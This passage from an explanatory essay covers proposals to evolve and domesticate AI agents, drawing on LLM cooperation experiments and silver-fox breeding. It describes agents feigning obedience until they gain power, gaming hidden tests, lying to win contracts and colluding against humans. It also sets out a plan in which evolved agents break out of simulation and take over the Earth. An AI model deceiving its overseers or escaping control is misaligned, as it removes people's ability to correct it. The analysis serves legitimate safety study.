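where *q* is the probability of knowing the recipient's reputation. This is Hamilton's rule with knowledge in place of kinship. If each gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver, agents must know each other's reputations more than half the time. There is a further problem with agents who help everybody, including cheats. They do just as well as those who discriminate, and if they become common, cheating pays again. Stable norms therefore require agents to refuse to help cheats, and protect the reputation of those who refuse.

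### Populations of language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether such norms would arise among language models. Twelve agents played a giving game in which every gift doubled in value. The richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and found increasingly elaborate ways to punish free riders. Those based on GPT-4o became more distrustful. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The experiment had no control without selection, so some of the change could have come from the way each model rewrites strategies.

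Another method is to ask a model for a complete Prisoner's Dilemma strategy and turn it into code. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) did this with instructions to take an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and found that selection tended to favour cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and three styles of prompt. In each run, 12 agents competed until only one attitude remained.

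When the three attitudes started with equal numbers, cooperation won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality narrowly led in the other two. Zúñiga Bolívar also tried starting with eight aggressive agents out of 12 and reversing 10% of moves at random. By chance alone, aggression would then have won 67% of runs. It won 52% to 77%, and fell below the chance rate in nine of the 12 combinations. Selection seems to have helped aggression only when some moves were reversed, and only in three combinations, all using Gemini models.

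Large anonymous groups did much worse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each gave an AI assistant either a selfish or a collective instruction. The assistants played three games in groups, seeing only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Users then tended to copy the model and instruction of users whose assistants had scored higher. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

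| Game | Collective instruction, groups of 4 | Collective instruction, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Group size matters in the shared fund because the game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. Someone who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these do so well that other users copy them. Willis and colleagues caution that their model leaves out communication and many of the reasons people have for choosing an assistant.

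Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why the two studies differ. A likely reason is that players in a two-person game can punish a partner who cheats, but in an anonymous crowd they can't punish cheats without hurting everyone.

In all these experiments, the models had already learned from human writing, including a large literature on tit for tat. Their willingness to cooperate may therefore owe more to training than to selection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) hints at this. As the stakes rose, fixed language-model agents became more cooperative overall, while a standard evolutionary model moved towards defection. But the paper describes the contrast as descriptive, because it compares two different kinds of thing.

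### Kindness to outsiders

Agents that treat one another well won't necessarily treat people well. A person shares no genes with an evolved program, so *r* is zero and Hamilton's rule never favours a sacrifice for a person's benefit. Repeated dealings encourage kindness only while people can return favours or retaliate. Reputation helps only if other agents see how people are treated and respond to it. If a population of agents stopped needing people, none of these mechanisms would protect us. Skilful cooperation could even make matters worse if agents used it to collude against humans, which Vallinder and Hughes note nobody would want.

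Human kindness reaches further than these rules would suggest. People adopt unrelated children, feed stray cats and campaign for farm animals they will never meet. Sympathy evolved among relatives and partners, but it responds to cues, such as an infant's crying, that also occur outside those relationships. So the gap between drives and incentives that worries Yudkowsky might also lead evolved agents to care about us.

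It would be rash to count on evolved agents caring about people. Agents that evolved in a world without people would have no particular reason to respond to a human face or voice. People's own treatment of outsiders is also mixed, since they keep pets but also run factory farms and have driven many other species to extinction. Lehman suggests that empathy and moral instincts are, in an abstract sense, an evolved solution to the problem of agents that do harm while pursuing their own goals, but these instincts have protected people's neighbours much better than they have protected other animals.

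Ecoffet and colleagues ask how likely evolution was to produce moral values like ours, and which selection pressures would make such values more likely. They also discuss moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If moral realism is correct, intelligent agents might reason their way to the same moral conclusions as people. But if the orthogonality thesis is also correct, an agent could know that cruelty is wrong and still not care.

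An experimenter could instead put people, or simulated people, into the agents' world from the start and let the agents that treat them well leave more descendants. Thomas Kwa's plan to reproduce the sources of human values likewise relies on choosing the conditions under which agents develop. But selection would act only on the agents' behavior, so they might come to care about people, or only about the rewards people had always brought them.

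## Proposals to domesticate evolved agents

An experimenter who chooses the conditions of evolution has only loose control over the goals the agents evolve. Ray planned to forgo even that control in his network reserve, where he would let programs evolve wild and then tame the useful ones.

### Ray's order of work

Ray expected the work to go roughly like this:

1. Digital naturalists explore the reserve and publish what they learn about the behaviour, ecology and evolution of its programs. Ray had spent twenty years doing the same in tropical forests.
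2. When a naturalist spots a process with a possible use, some of the programs that perform it go to a laboratory for study and to a farm for breeding.
3. Breeders strengthen the useful behaviour and weaken wild habits. They may also insert code that a person has written or that comes from another program.
4. The finished programs lose the ability to reproduce, and they run on machines that introduce no mutations, so they can't evolve further in the hands of users.
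5. Companies sell the tame programs, perhaps after translating them into faster code. The wild ones stay in the public domain, where anyone can try to domesticate them.

He didn't think taming would always work. He noted that alligators can't be domesticated, although people ranch them for their hides. In *Reaping the Harvest*, a 1997 version of the plan, he added that people use some products of evolution more or less in their wild form. Neither option would suit a general intelligence, because ranchers rely on fences and on being more intelligent than their animals.

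Ray gives two reasons for leaving evolution alone until it has produced something complex. Breeders turned poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but they could not have bred corn from algae. Someone who had seen only algae could not imagine corn, and even with a full knowledge of corn would not know how to guide algae towards it. He pictures biologists landing on another planet just as complex life is emerging there, with full descriptions of rice, pigs and other useful organisms. He doubts that they could speed up the evolution of any of these, and thinks their interference would probably hold back the growth of diversity and complexity. They would do better to look through whatever evolved and find uses for it, as people did with the silk moth.

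Avida partly answers the second reason, since its experimenters got programs to evolve a function they had chosen in advance. But they knew which simpler functions to reward along the way, and nobody knows the equivalent steps for general intelligence. Ray is probably right that breeders can't steer simple replicators all the way to a mind. Breeders could still start selecting for tameness before the mind is complete, and several later proposals include this step.

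Ray also argued that people could check evolved code by its behavior, just as the owner of a guard dog can't inspect its brain but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. He thought evolution suited tasks of this kind but would be a bad way to produce accounting software, which has to be exactly right. A general intelligence would have to meet a standard closer to that of accounting software, because one serious lapse could do lasting damage.

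### Steering a search while it runs

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing, in small worlds where failure does no harm, whether anyone can steer an open-ended search. One experiment is to run a world for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers, much as Blount restarted evolution from frozen bacteria. If every copy ends up with cooperative agents, the cause was probably present when the runs split, and earlier splits could show when it appeared. If the copies end up very different, a good result in one run is poor evidence that the next will go well.

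Ecoffet and colleagues also propose training a controller to do the breeding. Researchers would give it an exact description of the ideal objective, and it would learn which search incentives lead to agents that meet that objective. Suppose the researchers want agents that share food with strangers. The controller might discover that occasional famines produce more of them than a reward for each gift does. Each lesson could require a complete evolutionary run, so the method is practical only in small worlds. People would also still have the harder job of putting what they want into code, as Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge.

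Alternatively, people could do the selecting themselves, change the incentives during a run, or stop an agent that is causing harm. Woolley and Stanley combined human choices with novelty search and found that this made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing whether it can also make the search safer. The amount of human labour is a problem, because a full POET run can try about 258 million variations, and one person judging each in ten seconds would need roughly 360 working years. A model trained on a sample of human choices could replace the judges, but the search might exploit the model's mistakes.

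People can stop a dangerous agent only after running it, so Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good agents without ever testing catastrophic ones. They propose a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution in each of many niches. The search would get one list of niches to fill and another to avoid, and it would fail if it found a high-scoring solution in a forbidden niche. In an easier version, the search would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without once testing one that crashes into a wall. Unlike crashes into walls, the dangerous things a general intelligence might do cannot all be listed in advance.

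Even agents that were friendly throughout a simulation might behave differently outside it. Researchers could study this by evolving agents in a crude simulation and testing them in a more accurate one, or by changing the physical constants of POET's obstacle courses after training. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed all these experiments but did not report results. They cited "killer bees", which came from an attempt to increase honey production, as a reason for humility.

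### Obedience

Breeders also have to decide what they mean by tame. An obedient agent does what it is told, even by a criminal. An agent that is fond of people wants them to do well, and may disobey them for their own good. An agent with values like ours cares about roughly what a decent person cares about, including things that have nothing to do with its owner. It may still compete with people, as people with ordinary values compete with each other for houses.

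The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a case for obedience in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). He thinks general intelligence could plausibly come from training many agents together in a rich simulated world, where each has to keep adapting to the others. The agents might be rewarded for something trivial, such as gathering virtual food. To get more of it, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways of communicating and form coalitions. Their motives would come largely from the same interactions, so the choice of reward might have little effect on those motives.

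This is a problem for plans that leave taming until last. Over a very long training, an agent might learn to gather resources because doing so nearly always helped. Its developers might then train it briefly to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. The agent could lose the old motive, or it could keep it, work out that hoarding will be easier once it has more power, and pretend to obey until then. In both cases, the developers would see an agent that runs the company well. Ngo thinks pretence is more likely, because it requires only one extra inference, while losing the motive means removing a goal that training has reinforced all along.

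Ngo would therefore start much earlier, by putting instructions from real or simulated humans into the agents' world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions would often conflict with the agents' existing goals, so that only following orders reliably earns rewards. Some could be orders that nobody would want an agent to carry out in the real world.

Readers of the post objected that agents might obey only because disobedience is fatal, and would stop obeying once they were out of the simulation. Agents might also learn to imitate the human voice from the sky by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", and selection would then favour agents that distrust any unusual instruction. Ngo accepted that feigned obedience is a risk for his own method too, but he thought that starting to teach obedience 20% of the way through training could be very different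 from starting 99% of the way through. This is plausible but untested, and the agents may be too simple to understand an instruction that early in training.

In the series *Shaping safer goals*, Ngo also suggests separating planners from workers. The planner gets detailed instructions for a task. The worker shares the planner's reward but gets only short commands, which may change at any moment. A worker that trains with many planners on many tasks does best by attending to what its planner wants, and gains little from having aims of its own. Ngo calls the series "speculative brainstorming". In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), he lists several arguments about how interactions between AIs might affect the risk, and says he does not believe all of them as stated.

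Others have taken up parts of the idea. Evan Hubinger included a version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), combined with tools for inspecting what the agent has learned. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* defends a similar goal because people can question and correct an agent that takes instructions, even if its training went partly wrong. In the 2026 conference talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques describes training several agents together for red-teaming, which means attacking a language model to expose its faults. This is a much narrower use than raising a general intelligence to be obedient.

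Luise Müller makes the philosophical case for domestication in *Domesticating Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She thinks it is a mistake to try to build machines that are moral in the way people are, because people can question and change their moral rules, while machines, in her view, can only learn to apply them. Dogs can't reflect on rules either, but breeding and training have made it possible for guide dogs and sheepdogs to work safely among people. Müller argues that people should treat AI agents in a similar way. Humans would write all the rules, take responsibility for what the agents did, as owners do for their animals, and ban any agent that nobody could keep safely.

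Müller's argument fits the specialised systems she discusses, such as care robots and hiring algorithms, but a general intelligence would be able to do what people can, including question rules. Her account also depends on control, because the definition of domestication she quotes requires people to have significant control over a species' reproduction and care. They might lose that control over agents more capable than themselves.

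### Affection

In *The canine model of AGI* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that chatbots could follow the same path as dogs. He points out that dogs got food, surgery and help with raising puppies because people liked them, while people mostly killed the nastier dogs or kept them away from children. Cooperating with humans therefore helped dogs reproduce, even though people sterilize many of them. Cowen thinks the chatbots that please people most will spread through recommendations and marketing, their owners will grow fond of them, and companies will eventually sell things to please the bots. He asks why so many people assume that humans and AI would have nothing to gain from trading with each other.

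But a market for companions selects for bots that people love, and people can love a bot that doesn't care about anybody. Cowen himself expects owners to spend too much money on their bots. A bot that flatters its owner and discourages visits from friends might sell well. Many buyers won't want affection. A company that needs an agent to bid for contracts may prefer one that wins, and lying helped agents win in Ying and colleagues' experiment.

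In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) expects competition and variation among AIs to be high, with new versions appearing from one second to the next. If so, agents will adapt quickly to whatever their buyers reward. Dogs adapted to people much more slowly, over thousands of years, so their owners had time to notice which ones were aggressive.

### Values like ours

Thomas Kwa's plan has the most ambitious goal, which is to evolve agents that share our values without anyone having to write those values down. He set it out in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* (2022) as a fallback in case nobody finds a way to give an AI human values directly. Evolution has produced creatures with human values once, so a sufficiently similar process might produce something close to them again. The plan has five steps:

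1. Researchers identify the features of human evolution that mattered for our values. Kwa's candidates include brains whose structure depends on genes, the ability to find out what others think by questioning them, and pair-bonding.
2. They design a training procedure, such as a series of simulated environments, that includes as many of these features as is practical.
3. If the evidence continues to suggest that no other approach will work, they run it.
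4. As the agents approach human ability, breeders may select the last few generations for cooperation with aliens (which is what we would be to them), concern for a wide range of beings, and caution about building AI.
5. The agents become superintelligent, break out of the simulation and take over the Earth before anyone builds something worse.

The loss of control in the fifth step is deliberate. Kwa had thought about the plan for about 25 hours and gave it less than a 20% chance of being a good idea.

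He thinks deception is probably not a great concern if the breeding is brief and ends before the agents surpass humans. In an optimistic case, he also hopes for as much selection as turned wolves into dogs, which he puts at thousands of bits. It would be hard to fit that much selection into a brief programme. By the simplest measure, breeding from the best half of a population supplies one bit of selection, and breeding from the best thousandth about ten. At ten bits a generation, even one thousand bits would take 100 generations. Crossover can make selection more efficient, but a few generations may well be too few. A longer programme would give the agents more time to learn what the breeders wanted to see.

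Many writers on AI risk also regard human values as fragile, so that losing even one could ruin the result. For example, beings with all our values except a liking for novelty might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Kwa replies that a list of values may be fragile even if the process that produced them is not. He takes seriously the possibility that fewer than 100 features of human evolution would be enough to get half the value of an AI that fully shared our considered values. He accepts that the plan would fail if our values depended on many incidental events that nobody can identify.

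Several commenters were doubtful. One argued that researchers who replace DNA, learning and the ancestral environment with crude substitutes are just training a network to do things that seem nice. Another thought that basic cooperation needs far less than a rerun of evolution, because it tends to emerge in repeated games where everyone can gain. This commenter made an exception for respect for weaker creatures, which people would most need from a superintelligence, and suggested encouraging it through a game in which agents don't know beforehand whether they will play the human or the animal in each round.

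The goal affects how much fragility matters. Kwa's agents would end up running the world, so any value they lacked might be missing from the future. An obedient agent that people can switch off needn't share all our values, but it must still behave safely in situations its training never covered. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers the worry that strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training could cause a catastrophe in such situations.

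### A test the agents don't know about

Breeders can select for a goal only if they can recognise it. Jacob Cannell proposed an elaborate test in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). Agents grow up in a simulated world, which he calls a simbox, and have to cooperate and compete to survive. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might resemble Minecraft.

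The designers arrange situations in which an agent's choices matter a great deal to others. Panels of people score how altruistically it behaves, and simpler AI systems learn to predict these scores so that testing can expand. The agents never see the scores, and the judges can examine the agents' thoughts as well as their actions. In the last test, one agent acquires magical powers. It can either sacrifice its own life to revive and empower all the others, or leave them dead and rule for ever. The designers can then copy the other agents out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

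Cannell would use the test results to choose between designs for minds, whereas Ray would have bred from particular individuals. The test works only if the agents don't suspect they are being tested, so he would keep them in worlds without advanced technology, where they have no concept of a computer or a simulation. He thinks religion is the bigger problem, because agents who expect a god to judge them after death have a selfish reason to behave well. He would prefer worlds of atheists or, failing that, worlds whose religions reward things that have little to do with kindness.

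Agents that don't know about the test should be unable to cheat on purpose, but selection can still favour designs that merely look good to the judges. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market never learned how it paid them, yet selection still changed their behaviour. It would also be impossible to keep agents built on today's language models ignorant, because these models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and AI testing. Cannell insisted that nobody should let an untested AI learn from the internet, but developers have done so.

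Examining an agent's thoughts could help, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that a mind whose architecture evolved might take inordinate effort to understand. Cannell partly avoids this problem by assuming that designers will copy the brain's architecture.

### Rivals who don't wait

Kwa thinks simulating the evolution of a whole species would be many orders of magnitude slower than other routes to AI. Some of that waste is easy to remove. Simulated newborns could receive memories directly instead of taking 20 years to grow up, and they wouldn't need bodies that weigh 50 times as much as their brains. Gradient methods might replace much of the evolution. With these savings, developers might accept the plan if it took three times as much computing as building an AI with no regard for its values, but probably not if it took 1,000 times as much.

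Almost all of this cost comes from evolving the minds. Taming them would add little if, as Kwa hopes, it took only the last few generations. Ngo's method adds instructions to the training of agents together in simulated worlds. It could also add fairly little, but only if developers were already using that kind of training to reach general intelligence. The leading developers instead began by training on human text.

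### What the agents might suffer

In a population of constant size, each birth requires removing another agent, and breeders remove the ones they like least. Deleting a mind that can suffer or that wants to go on living raises moral concerns that do not arise when the reaper deletes an 80-instruction program from Tierra.

Müller holds that AI agents have no moral standing because they feel neither pleasure nor pain and have no interests, so people may give them all the burdens of cooperation and keep all the benefits. She was judging the AI of the time, including the language model GPT-3, and her view is harder to extend to agents that evolve. Animals evolved pain because it helped them survive, and a simulated world that rewards survival could produce something like it, though whether a program can feel anything is unsettled.

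Kwa's plan becomes more troubling as it succeeds, because agents with values close to ours would probably resemble us in other ways. If they began developing their own dangerous AI, he would consider stopping the simulation. One commenter pointed out that people with very similar values disagree about whether simulated minds matter at all. Cannell's agents would live in harsh worlds, and most would die without learning the purpose of the contest.

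Experimenters could avoid some of this harm. They could store an agent that fails a test instead of deleting it, and Cannell's last test already involves reviving dead agents and offering them a choice of worlds. But reviving an agent doesn't undo its suffering. Experimenters could also reward cooperation rather than make agents starve or fight, which would lower the risk of producing the violent minds that worry Clune. They could rule out suffering by keeping agents too simple to feel anything, but would then have to give up on evolving general intelligence, unless intelligence can exist without feeling.

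### Breeding willing servants

If the breeding succeeds and nobody suffers, the result might be a population of intelligent beings who want nothing more than to serve. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), diners meet a cow-like animal bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so. One diner is appalled, and another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

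The second diner has a point. Agents that enjoy serving would be getting what they want, and their breeders wouldn't have forced them to give up an earlier ambition. Sheepdogs seem to enjoy herding, and few people think breeders wronged them by making them that way. But willingness that a breeder has produced is hardly independent evidence that the arrangement is fair. Müller regards a society of masters and slaves as unacceptable because it denies people's moral equality, and it would deny that equality even if the slaves were content. She does not extend this equality to AI. If evolved agents did have the moral standing of people, it would apply to them, and Ray's routine sterilization would be a grave wrong.

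This objection applies most strongly to breeders who want obedience, because they are trying to produce contented servants. Agents with values like ours would presumably object to slavery, including their own, so breeders who managed to give them those values could not expect them to remain servants.

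## What animal breeding shows about taming a mind

Every plan to tame evolved agents relies on selective breeding to change how a mind treats people. The best evidence that this works comes from silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in Novosibirsk, Siberia, in 1959. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after he died in 1985. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the project's first 40 years.

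Belyaev wanted to know why so many domestic species have floppy ears, curly tails or patches of white fur. He suspected these traits were side effects of selection for tameness, so he decided to select only for tameness.

### The farm-fox experiment

Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of these foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both, but a few were calmer and more curious.

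The test began when a pup was a month old. An experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead. The team repeated this every month until the pups were six or seven months old, and then put each fox in a class:

- **Class III** foxes fled from the experimenter, or bit when handled.
- **Class II** foxes put up with handling but showed no friendliness.
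- **Class I** foxes wagged their tails and whined.
- **Class IE** foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention, and sniffed and licked people as dogs do. The team added this class in the sixth generation.

In the years before 1999, the team typically let no more than 4% or 5% of the male foxes, and about 20% of the females, breed. It did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from their genes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) explains that the team also kept an unselected control line and bred a third line for aggression. Foxes in the third line behave aggressively towards people, according to *Sequence comparison of prefrontal cortical brain transcriptome* (Kukekova, Johnson and colleagues, 2011). Breeding can therefore make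 animals friendlier or more hostile, depending on what the breeder selects for.

Elite foxes, rare at first, became the norm within about 35 generations. The first two figures in the table come from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* and the others from Trut.

| Generation | Elite share of the tame line |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

After 12 generations, the tame foxes also had little more than half as much stress hormone in their blood as a control group, and by 28 to 30 generations the level had halved again. Ordinary fox pups start to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but tame pups started at nine weeks or later, which gave them more time to get used to people. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time, but all eventually came back.

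The foxes were friendly to people but not necessarily to one another. Pups tested in groups snarled fiercely at each other as they competed for the handler's attention. Agents that had evolved to please people might compete in the same way.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders can predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation that parents pass on to their offspring. Their product is the response, *R*, which is the change in the population's average.

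Suppose foxes average 4 out of 10 for tameness, and the breeder picks parents that average 6. If heritability (*h*²) were 1, the pups would also average 6. But some of the parents were tame only because of good experiences, which their pups won't inherit. To separate the effects of genes and experience, Trut's team moved newborn pups and embryos between mothers of different temperaments. They found that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reaction to people. With *h*² = 0.35, the response is 0.35 × 2 = 0.7, so the pups would average 4.7.

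The same calculation applies to the fox experiment if tameness follows a bell curve. The top 5% of males would average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females 1.40, so *S* is 1.73 and *R* is about 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations at that pace would raise the average by six standard deviations, a level that fewer than one founder in a billion would have reached. Breeding can therefore take a population far beyond its starting range by recombining genes it already carries.

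The foxes changed more slowly than this. If elite foxes are those above a fixed point on the curve, a rise from 18% to 35% means the average moved by only about half a standard deviation between the tenth and twentieth generations. There are several possible reasons. The team regularly brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, which would have diluted the gains. Selection may have been less strict in earlier years. Selection also tends to use up the genetic variation it depends on. The 35% figure may also include genetic effects that parents don't reliably pass on.

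A breeder of software would have an advantage over an animal breeder, because identical copies of an agent can take the same test many times. If 35% of the variation in a single test is genetic and the rest is luck, averaging ten tests raises the heritability of the score to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.065), or about 84%. But the equation predicts only the score. The agents' friendliness outside the test will improve only to the extent that the same genes affect behaviour in both settings.

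### Counting selection in bits

We can also measure breeding by how much information the breeder's choices could add to the genome. Choosing the best fraction *p* of a population adds at most log₂(1/*p*) bits. Breeding from 5% of males adds up to 4.3 bits, and from 20% of females up to 2.3. Each pup gets half its genes from each parent, so the maximum averages about 3.3 bits a generation, or about 130 bits in 40 generations. The real amount is lower because the breeder chooses some foxes for qualities they can't pass on.

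At that rate, even 1,000 of the "thousands of bits" Kwa estimated for dogs would take 300 generations. But 18% of the tame line was already elite after ten generations and at most 33 bits of selection, so making an animal friendly may take far less selection than Kwa's estimate implies.

Dogs also had far longer to change. People domesticated their wolf ancestors at least 15,000 years ago, according to *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*. At three years per generation, that is 5,000 generations, and half a bit per generation would add up to 2,500 bits. Much of this selection was unrelated to friendliness, since dogs also adapted to new food and new kinds of work.

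The fox figure amounts to about 16 bytes, half the length of one of the tiny programs in Cicala and colleagues' digital soup. Nobody could write instructions for befriending a human in 16 bytes, so the breeders must have been adjusting social behaviour that foxes already had. Trut notes that some of the adult foxes' calls seem to be holdovers from puppyhood. Agents that evolved in a world without parents or companions might have nothing similar to adjust, and breeders would then need much more selection to make them friendly.

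### The founders' history

Belyaev's foxes had a longer history with people than many accounts suggest. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Fur traders there had repeatedly failed to breed wild foxes, because most would not mate in captivity and females often ate their young. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton succeeded in the 1880s by giving the animals large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. In 1928 a promoter of the industry supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia.

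The Canadian farmers selected foxes for their coats. Lord and colleagues found no record that they deliberately bred for friendliness, but experts of the time thought docile foxes were more fertile, and photographs from 1922 show foxes that were unusually comfortable with people. *Being a Dog* instead describes the Canadian population as the product of more than 50 generations of selection for docility. Either way, Belyaev was selecting from differences his foxes already had, which helps explain his rapid progress.

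This history also weakens his explanation for the floppy ears and white fur, because Canadian farm foxes sometimes had both before he started. White patches were more common in his tame line than in the unselected line (12% against 1%), and so were curled tails (9% against 1%). But ears that stayed floppy past three weeks were very rare in both lines (0.23% and 0.17%). Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamer foxes within the tame line were more likely to have these traits. They add that chance can cause large differences between populations this small.

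Later measurements support part of this criticism. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) compared 73 skulls from the tame line, the unselected line and wild foxes from eastern North America. Wild foxes differed in skull shape from either farmed group about three times as much as the two farmed groups differed from each other, so the unselected foxes were a poor stand-in for wild ones.

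Other researchers defended the idea of a domestication syndrome, a set of traits that domestic animals tend to share. According to Gleeson and Wilson, Zeder argued in *Straw Foxes* (2020) that signs of the syndrome in the founders cannot disprove it. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues argued that Lord and colleagues' criteria were too strict and that a small core of shared traits remains. They agreed, however, that there is little evidence that the same genes cause them all. Gleeson and Wilson suggest that domestication changes the conditions under which animals of every species mate and raise young, so similar traits could evolve without a shared genetic cause.

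In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that tameness is the only trait all domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it by definition. They also found flaws in the evidence that domestication shrinks the brain. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domestic horses.

None of these critics denies that selection made the foxes friendlier. For taming AI, the founding foxes' history matters more than the argument over ears. Belyaev began after other people had already found foxes that could live and breed on a farm. When his institute tried to domesticate wild river otters, only eight of the 50 it caught contributed to the next generation, according to Trut, and Lord and colleagues report that the institute gave up. By contrast, rats whose ancestors had lived close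 to people changed significantly in behaviour within 13 generations. An evolved agent with no history of living alongside people might be more like the otters.

### How dogs came to attend to people

In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether Belyaev's foxes had also become better at reading people. When a person pointed and looked towards hidden food, pups from the tame line were as good at using these signals as dog puppies, and better than pups from the control line. Nobody had selected the foxes for this ability. It may have been a side effect of tameness, perhaps because an animal that isn't afraid of a person can pay more attention to what the person does.

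Animals can also gain this ability without being domesticated. Some dolphins and seals seem to understand that human signals are meant to communicate, according to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*. These animals, like the wolves that do well in such tests, have usually had years of intensive contact with people.

Dogs probably came to attend to people through both evolution and upbringing. Some researchers think the process began without any plan, when wolves moved into a new habitat around human camps. Those that were less afraid of people could get more food there and raise more pups. Darwin distinguished an early phase of "unconscious" selection, in which people changed animals without meaning to, from later "methodical" breeding for chosen traits. Methodical breeding can be quick if some animals already have the trait. Lord and colleagues cite a study in which breeding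 from unusually nervous dogs changed behaviour within three generations.

Each puppy still has to get used to people during its first weeks, before it becomes afraid of unfamiliar things. Trut thinks her foxes, too, would become fully doglike only through close contact with people. She and her colleagues raised several as pets and found them as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats. This suggests that breeders of evolved agents should choose agents that are easy to teach and then teach them well.

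The genetics of tameness is complicated. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015) confirmed earlier evidence that particular regions of DNA affect the behaviour of tame and aggressive foxes. In 2018 Anna Kukekova and colleagues published the fox genome and compared ten foxes from each of the three lines. They found 103 regions that might have been under selection and one gene, SorCS1, that was a strong candidate for influencing tameness. Breeders had by then been changing the foxes' temperament for almost 60 years without knowing which genes were responsible. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to tame a mind without understanding it, but a breeder working this way can only check the result by watching how the animal behaves.

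### Failures, and what breeding leaves in place

Some attempts to improve on nature have gone badly wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the "killer bees", which originated in the 1950s, when a breeder brought African honeybees to Brazil to cross them with European ones and some swarms escaped. Their hybrid descendants defended their nests far more aggressively than European bees and spread through much of the Americas. The breeder wanted more honey, but the escaped bees and their descendants evolved under natural selection, which did not favour gentleness.

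In 1935 scientists released cane toads in Australia to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did not control the beetles, but they multiplied and poisoned many of the native predators that ate them. Nobody had changed the toads by breeding, so this was a different kind of failure. It shows how hard it is to predict the effects of putting a creature into a new environment, even if its behaviour is familiar elsewhere.

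Breeders also can't select for a trait that doesn't vary. Fur farmers tried for decades to get foxes to breed more than once a year and failed, because natural selection had left foxes with little or no genetic variation in their breeding season. A few females in Belyaev's tame line did mate twice in a year, but none of the pups from the out-of-season matings survived to adulthood. If every agent in a population has the same dangerous drive, breeding from the safest ones will not remove it. The breeders would have to wait for a mutation or change the code themselves.

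Even successful breeding may leave old drives in place. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, domestication usually changes how easily something triggers a behaviour, but seldom removes the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another, but remained as motivated as before to perch and bathe in dust.

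Unlike perching, biting does harm. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years and still bite millions of them every year, usually because they are frightened, in pain or guarding something. People accept this risk because most bites are minor and a person can usually restrain a dog. The same rate of lapses would be intolerable in an agent that ran a power grid or could copy itself, and a record of calm behavior would not show that the agent had lost its capacity to attack.

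### When the animal is cleverer than the breeder

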